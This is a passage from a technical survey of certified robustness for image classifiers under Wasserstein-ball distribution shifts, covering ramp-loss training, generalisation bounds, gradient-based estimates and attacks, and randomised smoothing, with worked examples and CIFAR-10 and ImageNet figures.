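AOL's per-input guarantee is nine points below that of the larger LipNeXt, but its W2 guarantee is slightly better. AOL classifies fewer pictures correctly, but more of them have large radii, and moving those uses more of an adversary's average budget. The rounding probably puts AOL at a disadvantage for W1, because it counts every radius above 108/255 as 108/255. Differences of a point or two in the table may therefore come from the rounding rather than the networks.

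*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) also guarantees accuracy over Wasserstein balls. The method randomises the input, and the distance can measure changes in colour or brightness as well as pixel values. Such distances suit natural shifts better than the l2 norm does, because a small change in brightness can have a large l2 norm.

### Training for the worst error rate

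Ho-Nguyen and Wright use the formula to look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate over a W1 ball, rather than to certify a finished classifier. The more common approach minimises the share of training inputs within ε of an error, so it treats an input just beyond ε as safe. Another option is to maximise the average distance to the nearest error, but Ho-Nguyen and Wright report a result by Fawzi and colleagues that classifiers with fewer errors tend to have smaller average distances.

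When the budget is very small, the adversary can move only part of the mass of the closest input. The worst error rate is then the ordinary error rate plus ρ/η, where η is the smallest distance among correctly classified inputs. The best classifier therefore has the largest η among those with the fewest training errors. This extends the maximum-margin principle behind support vector machines to data that no classifier separates perfectly.

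With N equally weighted examples, this result requires ρ to be less than the largest achievable η divided by N. If that η is 0.1 and there are 50,000 training pictures, ρ must be below 0.000002. For realistic budgets, a different characterisation applies. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst error rate is at most α exactly when

α × (average distance of the α share of inputs closest to an error) ≥ ρ.

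Statisticians call this average over the worst share of outcomes the conditional value-at-risk. In the ten-input example with α = 45%, the closest 45% are the misclassified input, the two at 0.1, one at 0.2 and half of the other at 0.2. Their average distance is 0.5/4.5 = 0.111, and multiplying by 0.45 gives the budget of 0.05. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate α has the largest average distance over the most vulnerable α share of its inputs. Increasing the distance of inputs that are already far from the boundary does not lower α.

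For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is m divided by the dual norm of the weights, or zero if m is negative. Multiplying all the weights and the constant term by the same positive number changes no prediction, so the training method can choose the scale at which the ramp ends at m = 1. The training problem then becomes

minimise ρ‖w‖* + average of R(m),

where w now stands for the weights, and R(m) is 1 for m ≤ 0, 1 − m between 0 and 1, and 0 above 1. In the logistic example, reducing the dual norm from 2 to 1.905 gives every training input m = 1. The ramp loss is then zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.905 = 0.19, the worst-case error rate found above.

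The formula has the same penalty as the robust support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m). The hinge loss grows without limit for confident mistakes, so a single mislabelled example far from the boundary can pull the boundary towards it. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, which limits that example's effect on the objective. However, the ramp loss is not convex, so training can stop at a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

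Ho-Nguyen and Wright found this less of a problem than one might expect. They generated linearly separable data from three distributions with 5 to 40 input coordinates and minimised a smoothed version of the objective from 20 random starting points. With enough examples, all 20 runs reached the same solution on every dataset. The number of examples needed ranged from 800 to 12,800 and grew roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates. They also proved that, for separable data from certain spherically symmetric distributions, the global minimum is the only point where a descent method can stop.

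In another experiment, they corrupted about 5%, 10% or 15% of 10,000 training examples by flipping their labels and moving them further from the true boundary. As the share of corrupted examples grew, test error rose sharply with the hinge loss but changed much less with the ramp loss. For every share of inputs, the conditional value-at-risk of the distance was also at least as high with the ramp loss as with the hinge loss. Because the test data were clean and the corrupted examples were part of the distribution at the centre of the Wasserstein ball, the experiment shows the benefit of capping the loss but does not test the worst-case guarantee.

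All these experiments use linear classifiers, for which the distances are exact. For a deep network, training could apply the ramp loss to the certified radius instead of the exact distance. The average of that loss, plus ρ divided by the ramp's width, is an upper bound on the training set's worst error rate.

### From the test set to new data

All the error rates so far concern Wasserstein balls around a fixed set of examples. The owner cares about unseen pictures, which come from an unknown distribution. A ball large enough to contain that distribution would cover them, but its radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N examples with d coordinates, which is far too slow for images.

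Another obstacle is that if labels cannot change, the ball contains only distributions with exactly the same class frequencies as the sample. If 10.1% of the sample but 10.0% of all pictures are cats, the true distribution is outside the ball at every radius. The ball can contain it only if the distance κ between different labels is finite.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoids the slow rate by dropping the requirement that the ball contain the true distribution. To bound the true average loss, it is enough that some distribution in the ball has a loss at least as high. For one fixed loss with Lipschitz constant L, he proves that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

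true average loss ≤ sample average + L√(τt/N).

The constant τ measures how spread out the true distribution is. On a bounded set, it can be set to twice the square of the largest distance between two points. The rate N^(−1/2) no longer depends on the dimension, but the dimension can still enter through τ. For CIFAR-10 images in the l2 norm, ignoring labels, the largest squared distance is 3,072, so τ is 6,144. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the radius √(τt/N) is 1.36. A ramp loss of width 108/255 has a Lipschitz constant of 2.36, so the penalty is 1.36 × 2.36 ≈ 3.2, which makes the bound vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. The true τ may be much smaller for real images, but using a smaller value requires a proof.

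A bound for one fixed loss also does not cover a network trained on the same data. Training could select a network whose loss happens to be low on that sample, so the bound has to hold for all candidate networks at once. One of Gao's results does this by adding a term to t that grows with the number of parameters. LipNeXt has 256 million parameters and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the square root of their ratio is about 72, before multiplying by √τ. Gao's more refined analysis can remove the dependence on dimension for some models, including certain linear and kernel classifiers.

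Gao's bounds for whole classes of models also contain a small error term, of order 1/N in the main results. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes such terms for general classes of models. With high probability, the worst-case loss over the ball around the sample is itself an upper bound on the true loss, without the slow rate. The guarantees can also cover a distribution that shifts between training and use.

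*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends this result to networks with ReLUs and other functions with kinks. The theorem requires a bounded set of inputs and a radius of more than α/√N, where α is a constant that depends on the class of models. The proof also shows that, for larger radii that are not too large, the worst case over a ball of radius ρ around the sample is at least the worst case over a ball of radius ρ − α/√N around the true distribution. So α/√N of the radius covers sampling error, and the rest covers perturbations by an adversary.

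For deep networks, the theorem gives the rate but not a usable number. The constant α grows with the square root of the number of parameters and depends on a quantity that Le and Malick estimate only for linear models. The theorem also requires continuous losses, which excludes the 0–1 loss but allows a ramp loss of the margin.

The theorem also assumes that the critical radius is positive. Each model has an average transport cost for moving the data to where its loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these averages over the class. A network whose weights are all zero gives every picture the same scores. If every label then has the same loss, moving the inputs can't increase the loss, so the critical radius is zero. The class must therefore exclude such networks, just as the linear examples of Le and Malick keep the weights away from zero. A class that contains very fragile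 networks has a small critical radius and needs more data.

Chu's generalisation bound based on concave certificates depends on the input dimension n, because it uses a transport budget of about N^(−1/n). Gao mentions bounds by Sinha and colleagues, and others, that keep the radius fixed as the sample grows.

The problem is much easier for a network that is already trained. If the test pictures played no part in training, the network does not depend on them, so we don't need a bound over a class of networks. We choose a ramp width w before looking at the test results. Each test picture then gives a number between 0 and 1, the ramp loss of its certified radius. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, shows that the true average exceeds the average over N test pictures by more than s with probability at most e^(−2Ns²). For N = 10,000 and 95%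 confidence, s is 0.0122.

The ramp loss has Lipschitz constant 1/w, so the Lipschitz bound holds around the true distribution as well as around the test set. With 95% confidence,

worst error rate around the true distribution ≤ average ramp loss on the test set + ρ/w + 1.2 percentage points.

Neither the number of pixels nor the number of parameters appears in the bound. For the larger LipNeXt at a W1 budget of 36/255 and a width of 108/255, the average ramp loss with rounded radii is 41.6% and ρ/w is 33.3%. Adding 1.2 points to their sum gives a worst-case error rate of 76.1%, so the guaranteed accuracy falls from 25.1% on the test set to 23.9% on new pictures. By the same argument, the per-input guarantee falls from 73.2% to 72.0%.

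An owner who wants to pick the best width after seeing the radii can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It bounds the share of pictures whose radius falls below a given value, for all values at once, and the allowance here is still 1.2 points. If the owner tests 100 networks on the same test pictures and keeps the best, the allowance has to cover all 100 and rises to about 1.9 points. Nobody knows how many networks researchers have compared on the same 10,000 pictures of a public benchmark such as CIFAR-10, so the confidence level there is reliable only with fresh test data.

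## Guarantees that avoid the network's Lipschitz constant

1-Lipschitz networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, so an owner who wants to keep an ordinary network needs a guarantee that doesn't use its Lipschitz constant. If the loss is smooth enough, gradient ascent can solve the dual problem directly. For small budgets, the gradients at the data points give a quick estimate of the worst case. Adding random noise to the input turns any network into a classifier with a known sensitivity.

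### Solving the dual problem for smooth losses

The search that strong duality requires for each training example is unreliable for a deep network, because the penalised loss can have many local maxima. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove the extra maxima by putting a heavy penalty on squared distance. For an input x with a fixed label, they compute

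v(x) = largest value of { ℓ(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖² } over all x′,

where the norm is l2 and γ is a chosen value of the multiplier λ.

Suppose that the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant C. Along any straight line, the slope of the loss then changes by at most C per unit of distance, while the slope of the penalty changes by exactly 2γ. If γ is above C/2, the expression in braces curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. Gradient ascent reaches that peak from any starting point, and its error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. For any W2 budget ρ, the peaks give the bound

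R2(ρ) ≤ γρ² + average of v(x).

The bound is exact if ρ equals the root mean square distance from the examples to their peaks.

In the earlier logistic example, every training input has a loss of 0.30, the weights have a norm of 2, and C is 1. With γ = 2 and a step size of ¼, each input is 0.130, 0.156, 0.162 and 0.163 from its starting point after the first four steps of gradient ascent. The loss after the fourth step is 0.395, which is the exact worst case for a W2 budget of 0.163. For a budget of 0.1, keeping γ = 2 gives a bound of 0.362, slightly above the true worst case of 0.356, and raising γ to 3 closes the gap.

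Gradient ascent approaches the peak from below, so stopping early gives a value slightly too low to be an upper bound. The shortfall is at most the squared length of the gradient at the stopping point, divided by 2(2γ − C). In the example, this limit is less than 0.0001 after two steps, but calculating it requires a value for C.

Sinha and colleagues also train networks this way. The algorithm repeats three steps:

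- Draw a training example.
- Move it towards its peak by gradient ascent, with 15 steps in the experiments.
- Update the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the moved example.

If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, training provably approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, though it takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The usual form of adversarial training sets the same distance limit for every example, whereas this method moves an example further if its loss is steeper. The designer chooses γ, and the resulting root mean square distance is the budget.

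### The population certificate and the experiments

The bound also extends from the training set to the true distribution if an error term is added. Sinha and colleagues prove that this extended bound holds with high probability for every network in a class, every budget and every γ simultaneously. With k network parameters and n training examples, the error term scales like √(k/n). They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical applications, and they omit it from their plots of the certificate.

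Someone with a trained network and fresh test pictures can avoid most of this error. If the loss lies between 0 and M, so does v(x), and the Hoeffding argument from the previous section applies. With 10,000 test pictures, 95% confidence and a γ chosen in advance, the allowance is 1.2% of M. This is small for a ramp loss but can be large for cross-entropy, because M can be large.

The MNIST experiment used a convolutional network with ELUs, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, and γ = 0.37. All the training methods compared, including ordinary training, gave at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test digits. Under projected gradient attacks in the l2 and l-infinity norms, the network trained with the new method made the fewest errors. The certificate, without its error term, stayed above the estimated worst-case loss on the test set. In a separate comparison at large budgets, networks trained against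 l-infinity attacks resisted those attacks better than the new method's network did.

Sinha and colleagues also applied the idea to a simulated cart that must balance a pole for up to 400 time steps. They trained one agent normally and another with adversarial changes to the cart's movements, then altered the simulation's physics.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, steps | Robust agent, steps |
|---|---|---|
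| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The gains are large and show that this kind of training can help against changes nobody simulated. But both agents used lookup tables instead of neural networks, and the experiment did not include a certificate, so it doesn't test the guarantee for deep networks.

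### Another Lipschitz constant

The certificate avoids the Lipschitz constant of the loss but depends on C, the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient, which is also hard to compute. For a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, the gradient of a score has a Lipschitz constant of at most β‖M₂‖‖M₁‖², where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices and β is the largest curvature of a unit. Because the first layer's norm is squared, this bound can be even more pessimistic than the product of the layer norms.

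Sinha and colleagues did not bound C for the MNIST network. They suggest an approximate check that computes the loss's curvature at each training example. At γ = 0.37, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. At half that γ, which allows larger moves, strong concavity failed for more than 10%. In these cases gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak, and the certificate may be lower than the true worst case.

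Passing the check at every training example would not prove the certificate valid, because the loss may curve sharply elsewhere. For example, the loss 1/(1 + e^(−50(x−1))) rises from almost 0 to almost 1 near x = 1. At a data point x = 0, its slope and curvature are practically zero, so the check succeeds with γ = 0.5. Gradient ascent from that point stays there and returns v = 0. But moving to x = 1.1 gives a loss of 0.99 with a penalty of 0.61, so v is at least 0.38.

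For this loss, C is about 240, so a valid guarantee from gradient ascent needs γ above 120. The term γρ² then exceeds 1 for any budget ρ above 0.09, which makes the bound vacuous. Sharp transitions between classes therefore limit the method to very small budgets.

ReLU networks have no finite C because their slopes jump. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the best destination is NP-hard for these networks. The argument also fails if the cost is the squared l-infinity norm, which does not curve in every direction. The guarantee therefore holds only for smooth networks and W2 budgets in the l2 norm, and it limits the loss rather than directly limiting errors.

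### Estimates from gradients

For a very small budget, the loss is almost linear over the distances that matter. If the gradient at an example has dual norm g, moving the example by t in the best direction raises its loss by about tg. Dividing the budget optimally among the examples gives

Rp(ρ) ≈ average loss + ρ × (average of g^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For W-infinity, the factor multiplying ρ is the average gradient norm, and for W2 it is the root mean square. For two examples with gradient norms of 1 and 7, these factors are 4 and 5. Under a W2 budget of 0.1, the adversary moves the first example by 0.02 and the second by 0.14, which raises the average loss by 0.5.

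*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) takes this formula from a theorem by Bartl and colleagues. *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021) proves that for p ≥ 2 the error is at most proportional to ρ² if the second derivatives of the loss are bounded. W1 is excluded because its adversary can move a little mass so far that the linear approximation no longer applies.

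The estimate needs only one gradient per example, but it can be too low. In the logistic example, the loss has a slope of 0.52 at every training input.

| Budget | Gradient estimate | True adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.352 | 0.356 |
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 1.277 |

For a convex loss, the estimate never exceeds the true risk, because the tangent to a convex curve lies below it. Adding Cρ²/2 gives a valid upper bound for W2 and W-infinity, which is 0.357 in the first row. But this bound requires the same constant C as the gradient-ascent certificate, so it is not as quick to compute as the estimate alone.

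### Attacks and accuracy estimates on RobustBench

The formula also leads to an attack. For a W2 budget, Bai and colleagues repeatedly move each image along its gradient by a distance proportional to the gradient's norm, then project the altered dataset back into the W2 ball. For W-infinity with the l-infinity norm, the attack becomes ordinary projected gradient descent.

The attack's results depend heavily on which loss it maximises. Cross-entropy keeps rising after a picture is misclassified, so the attack wastes budget on that picture. The DLR loss, a common alternative, has the same problem. It takes the difference between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, then divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Bai and colleagues therefore set the DLR loss to zero for misclassified pictures. The table gives the average accuracy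 of leading RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | l-infinity, budget 8/255 | l2, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| W-infinity, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W2, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W2, rectified DLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The W2 ball contains the W-infinity ball of the same radius, so accuracies above the AutoAttack figure in the same column come from weak attacks. The earlier results of Le and colleagues show that stronger W2 attacks can lower accuracy further.

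Bai and colleagues also estimate accuracy without running a full attack. Let V be the average loss on all test pictures, V(ρ) the worst-case average loss, and W the average loss on misclassified pictures. Their estimate of the share of correct predictions that survive is

(W − V(ρ)) / (W − V),

with V(ρ) replaced by the gradient estimate or by the loss after one attack step. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy, V = 0.5 and W = 2.5, and the budget raises the average loss by 0.4. The estimate is then 1.6/2 = 80%, so the accuracy under attack would be 72%.

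The formula assigns every newly misclassified picture the typical loss of a misclassified one, here 2.5. But an adversary who pushes pictures just across the decision boundary may only need to raise each picture's loss to 0.69 or less. If the correctly classified pictures all start with a loss of 0.28, a rise of 0.4 in the average is enough to misclassify them all. The proof excludes this case by assuming that an attack hardly moves the distributions of correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, but shifting every picture by ρ violates this assumption even if no prediction changes.

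The result is also only asymptotic, so it gives little information about any particular budget. On a finite test set with no picture exactly on the decision boundary, a small enough budget ρ can't change any prediction under W-infinity, and under W2 it can change accuracy only in proportion to ρ².

For a batch of 100 images and the largest architecture in the comparison, computing the estimate and an upper estimate from a one-step attack took 1.46 seconds, while AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds. Bai and colleagues tested 60 networks designed for l-infinity robustness and 20 for l2, and found the estimates reliable at small budgets. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, however, some supposed lower bounds were false because they were higher than the accuracy measured under an attack. The estimates are useful for comparing networks quickly or choosing which ones to test thoroughly, but they can't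 certify a network's robustness.

### Why noise gives a Lipschitz bound

Randomised smoothing takes any base network and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the input. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the base network is most likely to choose under this noise. Let p(x) be the probability that the base network chooses a particular class for a noisy copy of x, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the l2 norm, whatever the base network.

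The proof follows the probability as x moves in some direction u of length 1:

- If η is the noise, p(x) changes at a rate of 1/σ² times the average of ⟨η, u⟩ over all noise, counting zero wherever the base network chooses another class.
- For a given p, this average is largest if the network chooses the class exactly when ⟨η, u⟩ is above some threshold. The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the normal density.
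- The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two rates gives 1/σ.

The worst base network is thus a linear classifier, whose transformed score has slope exactly 1/σ, and no other network gives a steeper score. The argument allows ReLUs and even standard attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz constant, because the smoothness comes from the noise.

As long as a class has a probability above ½, no other class can win the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is then positive, and it falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the prediction has a certified radius of

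σΦ⁻¹(p(x)).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.98, the radius is 1.03. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the radius formula in 2019 by another method. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev credit the Lipschitz argument to Salman and colleagues.

### Sampling costs and the chance of error

Nobody can compute p(x) exactly for a deep network, so the certifier classifies many noisy copies and calculates a lower confidence limit for p(x). Sun and colleagues use 10,000 copies and allow a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. This chance comes from the certifier's own noise, so an adversary can't increase it. Over 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

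Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate rules out smoothing where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The increase is modest for pictures that the base network nearly always classifies correctly. If all 10,000 votes agree, reducing the allowed chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the certified radius from 3.2σ to 3.0σ, and doubling the number of samples restores it. The chance of error never reaches zero, however, so smoothing can't provide a deterministic proof.

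The number of samples also caps the certified radius. A unanimous vote among 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise, as Sun and colleagues report for one CIFAR-10 classifier. All columns give certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
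| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

Sun and colleagues let the noise level σ vary between images. A separate network chooses σ, and they smooth that network too, so they can certify that its choice stays the same near the input. The final radius is the smaller of the certified radii for the choice of σ and for the predicted class, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up.

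Certifying an image by smoothing takes far longer than the single pass that a 1-Lipschitz network needs. On one RTX 4090, standard smoothing took 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and the version with variable noise 23 seconds. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 samples each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from replacing much of the sampling with an analytic approximation.

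Ordinary prediction is also slower, because the network must classify noisy copies of each input and take a vote. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible noise, but a small sample can produce a different winner when that vote is close. Certifiers are therefore usually paired with a prediction rule that abstains unless one class has a clear lead.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The base network has to classify very noisy images. Carlini and colleagues first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and then label it with an ordinary classifier. With σ = 0.5, their system reaches a certified robust accuracy of 52.4% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1.

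| System | Unaltered pictures | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, variable σ | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best figure may be slightly higher than 52.4%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that two related methods slightly exceeded the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues, but it used only 250 images, so each one counts for 0.4 percentage points. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of smoothing use at most 1,000 images. With a sample of 1,000, the margin of error on 52.4% would be about three points, far less than the 30-point lead over LipNeXt.

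The gap widens to 33 points on unaltered pictures, which suggests that LipNeXt's main problem at this radius is learning to classify ImageNet at all under its constraint. The smoothing system combines a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, and neither needs a small Lipschitz constant. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt trained with generated pictures has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, compared with 57.0% at 0.5 for smoothing. LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 86.6% for smoothing.

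### Smoothing over a Wasserstein ball

The radii from smoothing can go into the earlier formula for the worst error rate over a W1 ball, if the calculation allows for the small chance that some are false. Kumar and colleagues give a more direct guarantee for a classifier that adds noise to each picture once and outputs the base network's answer without taking a vote. Its accuracy is the average probability of a correct answer.

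Two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ and centres a distance t apart give any event probabilities that differ by at most 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1. Moving a picture by t therefore lowers its probability of a correct answer by at most that amount. This limit is concave in t, so, as with Chu's certificates, the average drop is at most the limit at the average distance:

worst accuracy over the W1 ball ≥ ordinary accuracy − [2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1].

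For σ = 0.25 and a W1 budget of 36/255, accuracy on noisy pictures drops by at most 22 percentage points, so a network that labels 75% of noisy CIFAR-10 pictures correctly has a guaranteed accuracy of 53%. For the same budget, the published figures for the larger LipNeXt trained without generated pictures give a guaranteed accuracy of about 25%, although it classifies 85.0% of unaltered pictures correctly.

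A deterministic classifier switches from right to wrong at the boundary, so an adversary gains a full error by pushing a picture just across it. With a single noisy prediction, the probability of error rises by at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance, so a small move adds only a fraction of an error. Taking a majority vote over noisy predictions restores the abrupt switch. A single noisy prediction therefore has the better guarantee, but it may give different answers for the same picture.

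Kumar and colleagues certified a whole distribution with 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, because the certificate needs only one average instead of a separate probability for every image. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under an attack that concentrated its budget on the most vulnerable images. The certificate is therefore informative, although an undefended network is a weak baseline.

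The same proof works for other ground costs. Kumar and colleagues model colour shifts by multiplying the red, green and blue values by powers of two and rescaling the picture. They measure distance by the exponents and add noise to those instead of to the pixels. For hue changes, noise spread evenly over the whole colour circle makes the accuracy independent of the shift. A similar method, which keeps one randomly chosen colour channel, certifies 87.1% accuracy for colour shifts of any size. These guarantees hold only if the chosen transformation accounts for the entire change, so a picture that becomes both redder and slightly blurred is outside the ball at every radius.

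The bound also works in reverse, from altered data to the original. Some people publish "unlearnable" pictures, with small changes meant to make any network trained on them fail on ordinary pictures. If a smoothed network is accurate on new pictures altered in the same way, the theorem limits its error on unaltered ones. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, smoothing prevented the large gap between the two accuracies but substantially reduced overall accuracy.

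### Wasserstein distance between two pictures

In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) use Wasserstein distance to compare two pictures rather than two datasets. They scale each picture's pixel values to add up to 1 and treat brightness as the mass to be moved. Moving 2% of the brightness by three pixels is a change of 0.06. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a change of at most 1, even if many pixels change from black to white.

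Any such change can be described as a set of flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels. If distance is measured in horizontal and vertical steps, the W1 distance is the smallest total flow that turns one picture into the other. Levine and Feizi therefore add noise to the flows and apply an existing smoothing certificate for the l1 norm. For straight-line distance, the certified radius is (σ/4) × log(p/(1 − p)), where σ is now the scale of the noise in the flows.

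This certificate covers one image at a time, so it does not by itself bound the error rate over a Wasserstein ball of data distributions. One could get such a bound by using the distance between images as the ground cost and putting the certified radii into the formula for the worst-case error rate.
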